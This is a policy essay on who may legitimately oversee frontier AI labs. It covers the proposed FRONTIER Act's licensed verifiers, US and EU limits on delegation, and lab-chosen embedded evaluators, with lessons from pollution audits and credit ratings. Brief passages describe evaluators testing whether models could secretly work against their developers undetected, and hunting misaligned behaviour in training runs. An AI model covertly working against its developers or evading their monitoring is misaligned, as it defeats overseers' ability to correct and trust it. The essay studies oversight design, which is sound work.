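An agency created for its expertise can advise a minister who keeps the decision, but one created to make a commitment credible has to be able to decide against the minister's wishes, which makes it a trustee. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe an agency's freedom as a zone of discretion, meaning the powers it has received minus the controls that politicians have kept. An agency with strong powers may therefore have little freedom if the president can dismiss its head at will.

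Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is stricter about when to create a trustee. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he argues that legislators should insulate an agency from daily politics only if there is a real commitment problem, outsiders can monitor the agency's goal, society's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and the available tools can be expected to work. He says the agency should not make major choices about who gains and loses, or about a society's values. He wants legislators to define its purposes, powers and procedures, require it to publish the principles it will follow, and settle in advance what happens in an emergency.

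Inflation passes these tests reasonably well, since a government can set a target of 2 per cent and anyone can look up the result. AI risk does much worse, because no legislature has agreed on an acceptable chance of catastrophe and results are nearly impossible to monitor. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 60 per cent if the annual risk were 1 in 20, and 99.5 per cent if it were 1 in 2,000. Voters would therefore learn rather little from a decade without a disaster about how well their overseer was controlling the risk. On Tucker's criteria, an AI overseer is not ready for the independence of a central bank.

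The legal scholar Peter Wills is more willing to trust officials. His *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as a system in which a government gives regulatory staff, such as bank supervisors, powers to gather information and considerable discretion over what to do with it. Wills accepts that supervisors have power and sometimes answer to hardly anyone, so he would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets these conditions, because no other approach can keep the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers.

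The first two conditions are easier to accept than the third. Detailed rules go out of date, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for its victims. But supervision can work only if a government can hire people who understand the models, and the labs can pay them far more. Tucker and Wills also draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of being precise. Tucker would leave a goal that nobody can state precisely to politicians, while Wills would give supervisors discretion because precise rules fail. Their views are easier to reconcile if officials get wide discretion over what to inspect and much less over how much risk the public must bear.

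### A bill that sets out the whole chain

The FRONTIER Act, the most complete American attempt to connect voters to a frontier AI assessor, is still a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September beyond its referral to two committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models.

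On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The text had still not appeared ten days later. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress.

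The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
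| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The compliance auditor would check whether a lab had followed its own safety framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, and would also assess the lab's governance and its response to the risks it detected. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the IVO's review. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for every framework.

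### From voters to Congress

Authority passes through the first link only if legislators settle the questions that need an elected person's judgment, in terms voters could hold them accountable for. The link fails when legislators write a statute that labels a choice about values as technical and leaves it to people further down the chain.

The FRONTIER Act's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A lab meets this standard if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Fathom (2026) welcomes this as a single public standard for labs and verifiers. A single standard is better than letting every assessor propose its own, as Connecticut does, but the definition includes no method for comparing benefits with deaths.

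Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion but might cause an accident that killed 10,000 people. Two assessors could both apply the statutory standard correctly and disagree about whether the model passes. The first puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 1,000, so it expects ten deaths. If it values a life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the risk costs $130 million and the model passes easily. The second puts the chance at 1 in 50, so it expects 200 deaths. At the same value per life, the risk costs $2.6 billion and the model fails.

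Better science might narrow the gap between their probability estimates, but it could not settle how much risk is acceptable. Congress could set that limit, for instance by capping the probability of mass death whatever the benefits. The July text leaves that choice to officials and private assessors.

The bill would also have cut some voters off from overseers they already had. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation singled out this displacement of state safeguards in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior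 Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

A fair argument for one national rule is that a model released in California reaches New York at the same moment. The objection to such a rule is strongest if the federal overseer turns out to be weak, because state voters would then lose a working institution without gaining an effective replacement. Trahan's November revision meets much of this objection. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision switches to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

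### From Congress to the agency

An agency needs a head, staff, money and a clear line of responsibility before it can use any power that a legislature gives it. The July text gives the Under Secretary a very large job but does little to establish the office. Its only provision for the position is a definition under which the Secretary of Commerce appoints the holder.

This official would have 180 days from enactment to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and the criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment. The official would also set up confidential channels for incident reports, review every report from a developer, maintain a public register and supervise the IVOs. The bill does not establish a staff or authorise a budget, and the fees it allows cover only the cost of registering large developers.

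The sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, was more generous than their July bill. It would have written the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte places the centre in the draft's first subtitle. The July bill would create a new office instead.

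Congress could still provide money in a separate spending law, and committees often add detail to a sparse bill. But the 180-day deadlines would start when the bill became law, whether or not anybody had been hired. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI properly. They call this a rough first estimate, but even a tenth of that staff would be hard to hire in six months.

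The method of appointment also weakens the link. The president nominates other under secretaries of commerce, and the Senate must confirm them. The US Constitution allows Congress to let a department head appoint "inferior officers", so the July arrangement may well be lawful. But the appointee would not face a public hearing where senators could ask how much risk he or she thought acceptable. Trahan's November revisions would require the Senate to confirm the head of the office, which would fix this problem but would not by itself provide a staff.

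The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine who falls under it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. Legislators may reasonably want to stop an agency from extending its own reach, but with this restriction they give up the speed that was one of the reasons for delegating.

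Members of the public would have somewhat more say at this stage than under most existing arrangements. The Under Secretary would have to propose regulations openly and consider comments before adopting them. As in New York, anyone could also report a critical safety incident, but the office would have to review only the developers' reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical essay on the bill, points out that a lab employee who reported an incident would have no protection from dismissal. The June draft had strong whistleblower protections, but the July text dropped all of them. This is a serious gap because the agency would depend on the labs for most of its information, and their employees might be able to correct it.

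### From the agency to a private assessor

The next transfer gives public authority to an assessor outside government. This can be legitimate only if the assessor applies the public standard competently, has no stake in the lab's success, and answers to an agency that can detect incompetence or a conflict of interest.

Fathom argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than any government could rewrite its rules. Stein and colleagues would leave only some of the work to private assessors. They compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear energy and finance, and found that public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks to outsiders were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. They suggest a mixed system for frontier AI, in which public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical tests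 that require access to a model's inner workings, and private firms under public oversight do most of the governance audits, security audits and tests of a model from the outside.

The nine cases show which arrangements governments chose, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well each one worked. Even so, their division of labour is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, which would give the most sensitive assessment of the largest labs to a private organisation.

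An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan that set out its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, any subcontractors, and its staff's qualifications. It would also have to explain how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

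Conflict-of-interest rules would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations, including the difficult question of how recently an assessor may have worked for a lab. For the separate compliance audit, the bill itself bars the auditor and the lab from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the lab from making payment depend on the result.

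The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed materially from its plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored by the lab. This gives IVOs a sensible incentive to report problems in writing. But the agency could enforce the rule only if it discovered that a verified model was unsafe, preferably before an accident. The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the agency, which would license IVOs because it lacked expertise, would need considerable expertise to recognise which findings looked suspicious.

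The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year to one committee in each chamber on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. It would also recommend changes to protect that independence. Legislators could learn from the report that all the IVOs had come to depend on three or four customers, which no single licence review would show, and they would then have to act on it.

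Under the July text, each lab would hire its own IVO. Stein and colleagues note that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has reason to be lenient so that it will be chosen again. Trahan's November revisions would remove that incentive by having the government assign evaluators, although an evaluator could still depend somewhat on a lab that pays its fee.

### From the assessor to the lab

An assessment is effective only if the assessor can see what it needs and a public authority can act on the findings. The July text is strong on access. A very large developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff on request, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limits in its report.

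The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so that the lab could not suppress it. The lab would then have fourteen days to tell the IVO how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of that response. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the lab would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. If the IVO later concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplementary report.

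A lab that obstructed this process could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A year-long breach could therefore cost $365 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation.

The July text contains no direct duty to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary would specify by regulation when corrective action was mandatory, and an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary for a possible emergency order. Until a risk became an emergency, the government would have few tools beyond the IVO's recommendations. Fathom supports the bill but wants powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

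The lab would publish a summary of each report and a redacted copy. If the redactions went too far, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general could ask for a review, but an ordinary reader could not. People harmed by a model could sue the IVO that had passed it only in cases of death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and perhaps nobody would apply for a licence. But this much immunity would leave victims entirely dependent on officials to discipline a careless verifier.

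### How much American law lets Congress delegate

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so courts must decide how much of it Congress may delegate to agencies. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. It has accepted instructions as loose as a direction to regulate in the public interest.

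The Court did not tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), though some lawyers had expected it to. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidise service in poor and rural areas, and the statute sets no maximum rate. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had made clear what policy the commission should pursue and where its authority ended. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks would probably pass the test too. Tucker's conditions require more than the Court does because a standard can be lawful even when Congress has not made the important choice.

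A separate rule lets private delegates help regulate an industry if they stay subordinate to an agency. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved them. In *Consumers' Research* a private company calculated the projections behind the contribution rate, and the projections took effect if the FCC did nothing for fourteen days. The majority still held that the FCC was in charge, because it could reject or revise the figures.

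An IVO under the July text also looks subordinate. It couldn't fine a lab or suspend a model, and the Under Secretary would approve its methods and could order a check of its work. A challenger might reply that the agency would not approve each assessment, so the IVO would in practice decide whether a lab was safe enough. That argument would be much stronger if Congress made the IVO's recommendations binding without letting the lab appeal to the agency.

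A third limit, the president's power to dismiss officials, bears directly on credible commitment. In 1935 *Humphrey's Executor* allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend that protection to the single director of an independent consumer-finance agency, and Caputo saw in that case a trend against accepting independent agencies as a legitimate constraint on the executive. *Trump v. Slaughter* then called into question the protection for multi-member commissions. President Trump had dismissed a trade commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of the causes listed in the statute, and in September 2025 the Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case.

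The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary no fixed term and no security against dismissal, so a president who wanted a favoured lab's model approved could replace the person responsible. Senate confirmation would make the replacement slower and more visible. State attorneys general are a better safeguard because a president can't dismiss them, and the bill would let them choose to receive the reports and sue for penalties themselves. But the US Attorney General could take over by bringing the same claims, and the state's case would then have to wait.

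### Shorter chains in the states and a different one in Europe

The chain of authority from voters to auditor is shorter in a state because the legislature can write the audit duty itself. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Illinois voters' representatives created the auditor's role by statute, and they can amend that statute without waiting for Congress. The difficulty for a state is finding people who can tell a good frontier audit from a bad one.

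The two California measures deal with different parts of that difficulty. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against some injury claims. Authority would have passed through an elected official, which is an advantage over the July text of the FRONTIER Act, but the legal benefit would have given developers a reason to look for the easiest certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before auditing AI systems, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to the state. The state would then know who is auditing, but enrolment, unlike a licence, doesn't certify that an auditor is competent.

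The EU keeps most of the chain of authority inside one public institution. The directly elected European Parliament and ministers from the national governments adopted the AI Act. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. A commissioner answers to the Parliament for the office. The Parliament can question that commissioner, but its ultimate sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, which is far too drastic for correcting one bad decision about a model.

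A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission then decides what to do. The experts can thus raise an alarm without having to decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

The code of practice has a weaker link to voters. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published the code in July 2025. Signing and following it is an accepted way for a lab to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission and a board of national representatives reviewed the code and found it adequate, but the Parliament never voted on it. Legislators wrote the duties in a few general sentences, so unelected experts determined much of what those duties mean in practice. Final responsibility stays with a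 public body because the Commission reviewed the code and can still enforce the Act against a lab that has signed.

EU law has a particular reason for this caution, the Meroni doctrine. An EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to its supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The doctrine comes from a 1958 case about a scheme to equalise the cost of scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The Court relaxed the doctrine somewhat in 2014, when it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain trades in emergencies, because the law tightly defined the conditions and courts could review the result.

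The AI Office doesn't raise this problem because it is part of the Commission, which holds the power. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it has to draw the legal conclusion itself. A European version of the IVO would raise the problem, because a private firm would decide whether a model's benefits outweighed the risk of mass death. That would look very much like the discretion that the Court refused to let the High Authority delegate.

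## Can an overseer chosen and paid by the lab have authority over it?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outside evaluators who now work inside the two labs, negotiated what they could see and signed agreements with them. No legislature appointed these evaluators, so their position rests on the labs' consent. That consent can justify much of what evaluators do inside the labs, but less of what the public might want from them.

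### What consent can justify

Consent changes what other people may do. Surgery without the patient's consent is normally an assault, and an evaluator who copied a lab's source code without permission would probably be committing a crime. Once the lab agrees, it has no grounds to complain, so its consent is a good basis for access.

A contract can also create duties. A lab might promise to hand over training records within a week and not to interfere with the evaluator's conclusions, while the evaluator promises to protect trade secrets. A lab that broke its promise would wrong the evaluator, who could ask a court for a remedy, usually money. So an overseer picked by the lab can have some authority over it, since the lab can't cancel its duties just because a finding embarrasses it.

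But a lab can give an overseer only the authority that the lab itself has. It can agree to follow an evaluator's view of acceptable risk, but it can't agree on behalf of the people its model might harm. Similarly, when a factory owner hires an inspector and accepts his verdict that a boiler is safe, the neighbours who would die if it exploded haven't accepted that verdict.

A lab's consent to oversight can also end. A fixed-term contract binds the lab only until the term ends, when the lab can decline to renew it. A public pledge is weaker because the lab can drop it without anyone else's agreement. Thomas Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound" is slightly too strong for a company, since breaking a pledge can damage its reputation and the Federal Trade Commission can treat some broken promises to consumers as deception. Even where California's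 SB 53 makes a lab's safety commitments binding, the lab can still amend them.

### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the current idea of an embedded evaluator on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders continuing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which means whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. It would look at the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.

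Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The work is similar, but a bank can't remove a government supervisor, whereas METR, the nonprofit he gave as an example, can stay at Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

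On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any ability to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
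2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency. It adds that the accord doesn't define what counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit. A company could comply by hiring a sympathetic firm and keeping its report private. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

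Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The appointment attaches a federal official to the accord, but an announcement can't give him the legal power to enter a lab or enforce a voluntary promise.

Informal government pressure may give evaluators more authority over labs. The policy writer Anton Leicht proposes that the White House tell labs it wants third-party evaluators inside them. He expects the labs to comply, partly because companies preparing to sell shares to the public won't risk suing the government. He would rather have a statute but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. He prefers private evaluators to government officials, to keep some distance between the state and the companies.

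Leicht admits that this way of governing is objectionable. If a lab agrees because it fears the White House, its agreement is poor evidence that it accepts the overseer, and no legislature has authorised the pressure. An overseer backed by such pressure might find more dangers than a purely voluntary one, but its claim to legitimacy would be weak, whether based on the lab's consent or on legislative authority.

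### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

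METR received stronger terms on 15 October. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

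These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

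OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

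The table compares the terms that these announcements and press reports give. A dash means that they give none.

| Evaluator and lab | Access | Funding | Choice of staff | Publication | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access planned; more limited at first | Anthropic | – | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators | Anthropic's approval |
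| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR | – | METR decides | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | – | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo interviews | Two reports | Confidentiality, security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | METR takes no money from AI companies | – | OpenAI says it seeks no approval over full reports | Confidentiality |
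| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | – | OpenAI approves which researchers it may consult | No results about internal-only models | Confidentiality |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | – | – | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | – |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei described, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. The OpenAI assessments answer specific technical questions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. The assessors also have no access to Slack, where much of a lab's daily conversation happens. He still welcomes the agreements as useful work by good organisations, if OpenAI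 treats them as a first step.

Under Apollo's rule on interviews, if an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour, and reporting the refusal at least lets readers know that something is missing. But OpenAI would be deciding whether to confirm a complaint about its own managers.

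### The dispute over independence

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture. They wanted evaluators that are not owned or controlled by frontier AI companies, do no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

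Accenture has trouble meeting the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A harsh evaluation by Faculty, which Accenture owns, could therefore hurt Accenture's partner. Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that pooled or government money should replace its own in the long term. It adds that evaluators make its responsibility for safety easier to verify without reducing it. This is a fair answer on the fee, but it doesn't address the joint business.

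Independence from a lab's money may not be enough. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including former White House adviser David Sacks have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the lab they evaluate, but Anthropic still decides who meets the criteria.

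The labs also fought over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. Yet both labs were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

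Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It acknowledged that it reserved a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Labs have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who moves between competitors could carry secrets with her. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single lab.

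Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected to its November agreements, arguing that the new terms let the company hide what it wants to hide. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face intrusion. Thezvi reports that OpenAI's stated reason for firing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain, given Altman's public promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

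OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also says that norms for embedded assessment are not yet settled. This explains why the terms are limited, but not why they fall so far short of the September pledge. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared and with whom. Even if they were fair, other employees may now be less willing to speak openly to assessors, who need them to explain what is missing from the documents.

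Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what investigators examine. OpenAI's terms fail that standard. METR's access to Anthropic comes closer to meeting it, though Anthropic still withholds its model architecture.

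### What an honest finding costs

Any of this can go wrong without a dishonest evaluator. In this invented example, an auditor finds a serious fault in a lab's safeguards and has to decide whether to report it. Reporting it would reduce the auditor's chance of renewing a $5 million contract by 60 percentage points. If the auditor passes the lab anyway, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will discover the false pass and impose a $20 million penalty.

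| Who decides on renewal | Expected cost of reporting the fault | Expected cost of a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 60% × $5 million = $3 million | 5% × $20 million = $1 million | False pass, by $2 million |
| A third party that ignores whether findings are favourable | $0 | 5% × $20 million = $1 million | Honest report, by $1 million |

The auditor in the first row loses $2 million by being honest. A larger penalty could deter it from being lenient, but with a 5 per cent chance of discovery the penalty would have to exceed $60 million, enough to bankrupt a small evaluator. Having a third party assign the auditor removes the reward for leniency without raising the penalty.

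In these figures, the whole $5 million contract counts as profit. If less than a third of it were profit, the auditor would already be better off financially being honest. But an auditor that also sells consulting to the lab, or runs a joint business with it, has more to lose than the audit fee.

Assigning an auditor to a lab doesn't make the auditor work hard. Suppose a thorough examination costs $1.5 million more than a superficial one, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault that only the thorough one would find. If a false pass has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and the penalty is $20 million, an auditor who skimps faces an expected penalty of $300,000 and comes out $1.2 million ahead. To make the thorough examination worth its cost, somebody would have to catch at least a quarter of the false passes, for instance by repeating some of the tests.

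METR pays for its own work, so it has no $5 million contract to lose, but it could still lose its access. That might hurt an evaluator that built its reputation and staff around working inside a lab almost as much as losing a contract would. Even so, the evaluator would have less reason to keep quiet than a firm that needed the fee.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested a change of this kind on real auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for some of the plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

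The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The economists randomly put 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. In the treatment group, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

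Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the reform probably did not work only by finding more honest auditors.

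The plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The plants had a reason to pollute less because the regulator could punish a plant whose auditor reported severe pollution.

The result is strong evidence that the old payment system encouraged false reports and that a different one can reduce them. It doesn't show how much assignment alone contributed, because the economists changed several things at once.

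Applying the Gujarat numbers to frontier AI would be a mistake. An engineer in Gujarat could take a second reading from a chimney and compare it with the first in the same units. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while there are only a handful of frontier labs and few organisations that can evaluate them. If evaluators were assigned at random from a pool of four, a lab would soon get the same ones again. Under a purely private agreement, the lab may also be the only body that can act on an adverse report.

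### Credit ratings and Enron

The market for credit ratings before 2008 had the same fault on a far larger scale. Banks packaged home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to assess them. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

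AI labs have much the same temptation to choose a lenient assessor as the companies that paid credit rating agencies. Leniency would probably take longer to discover in AI. Thousands of bad credit ratings were exposed within a few years, when borrowers stopped paying, but a lenient evaluator of AI models could look competent until a single disaster. Pressure from clients doesn't explain every bad rating, though, because the agencies also had faulty models of house prices.

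In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign some credit ratings to agencies, instead of letting issuers choose who rated them. The final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never introduced the system. This suggests that even when the incentive problem is known, it is hard to persuade an industry to give up choosing its assessors.

Financial audit is one field where reform did happen. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing huge debts. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered greatly to the partners and the Houston office that handled the account.

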